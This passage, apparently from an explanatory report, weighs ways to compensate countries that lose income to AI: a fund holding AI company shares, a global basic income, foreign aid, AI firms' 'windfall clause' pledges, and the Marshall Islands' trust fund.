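The country could try to insure itself by buying shares in foreign AI and chip companies. To replace $38 billion a year at a 5 percent withdrawal rate, it would need a $760 billion fund, more than one and a half times its annual output. A smaller fund would still cover part of the loss.

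#### Payments across borders

The Dutch artist Pieter Kooistra developed a plan for a worldwide basic income in the 1970s. More recently, a British organisation, World Basic Income, has aimed to pay everyone on Earth $10 a month. This would cost nearly $1 trillion a year, a little under 1 percent of world output. Each person would receive only 33 cents a day, well below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, although a dollar buys more in poor countries than in rich ones. The payment would help the poorest people a good deal but would not replace a call-centre salary.

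Rich countries' record on foreign aid gives little reason to expect even this much. Their official aid came to about $212 billion in 2024, less than a quarter of what the plan would cost. Only four donor countries in the OECD's aid committee met the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income that year, though the target dates from 1970. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, and foreigners who lose aid through such decisions cannot vote against them.

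Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI companies sign a "windfall clause", a binding promise to give away part of any profits that reach an extraordinary level, such as 1 percent of world output. The money could go to people in any country. A company loses little by signing early, when such profits seem unlikely, just as a basic income is easier to agree on before the winners are known. But 1 percent of world output is now more than $1 trillion a year, and a country could lose its call centres long before any company earned that much. Courts would also have to enforce the promise against what might then be the richest company in history.

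The Marshall Islands' payments come from an American trust fund, but the treaty that provides for the fund also gives the American military access to the islands, where it tests missiles at Kwajalein Atoll. Few countries have anything comparable to offer in return for an income.
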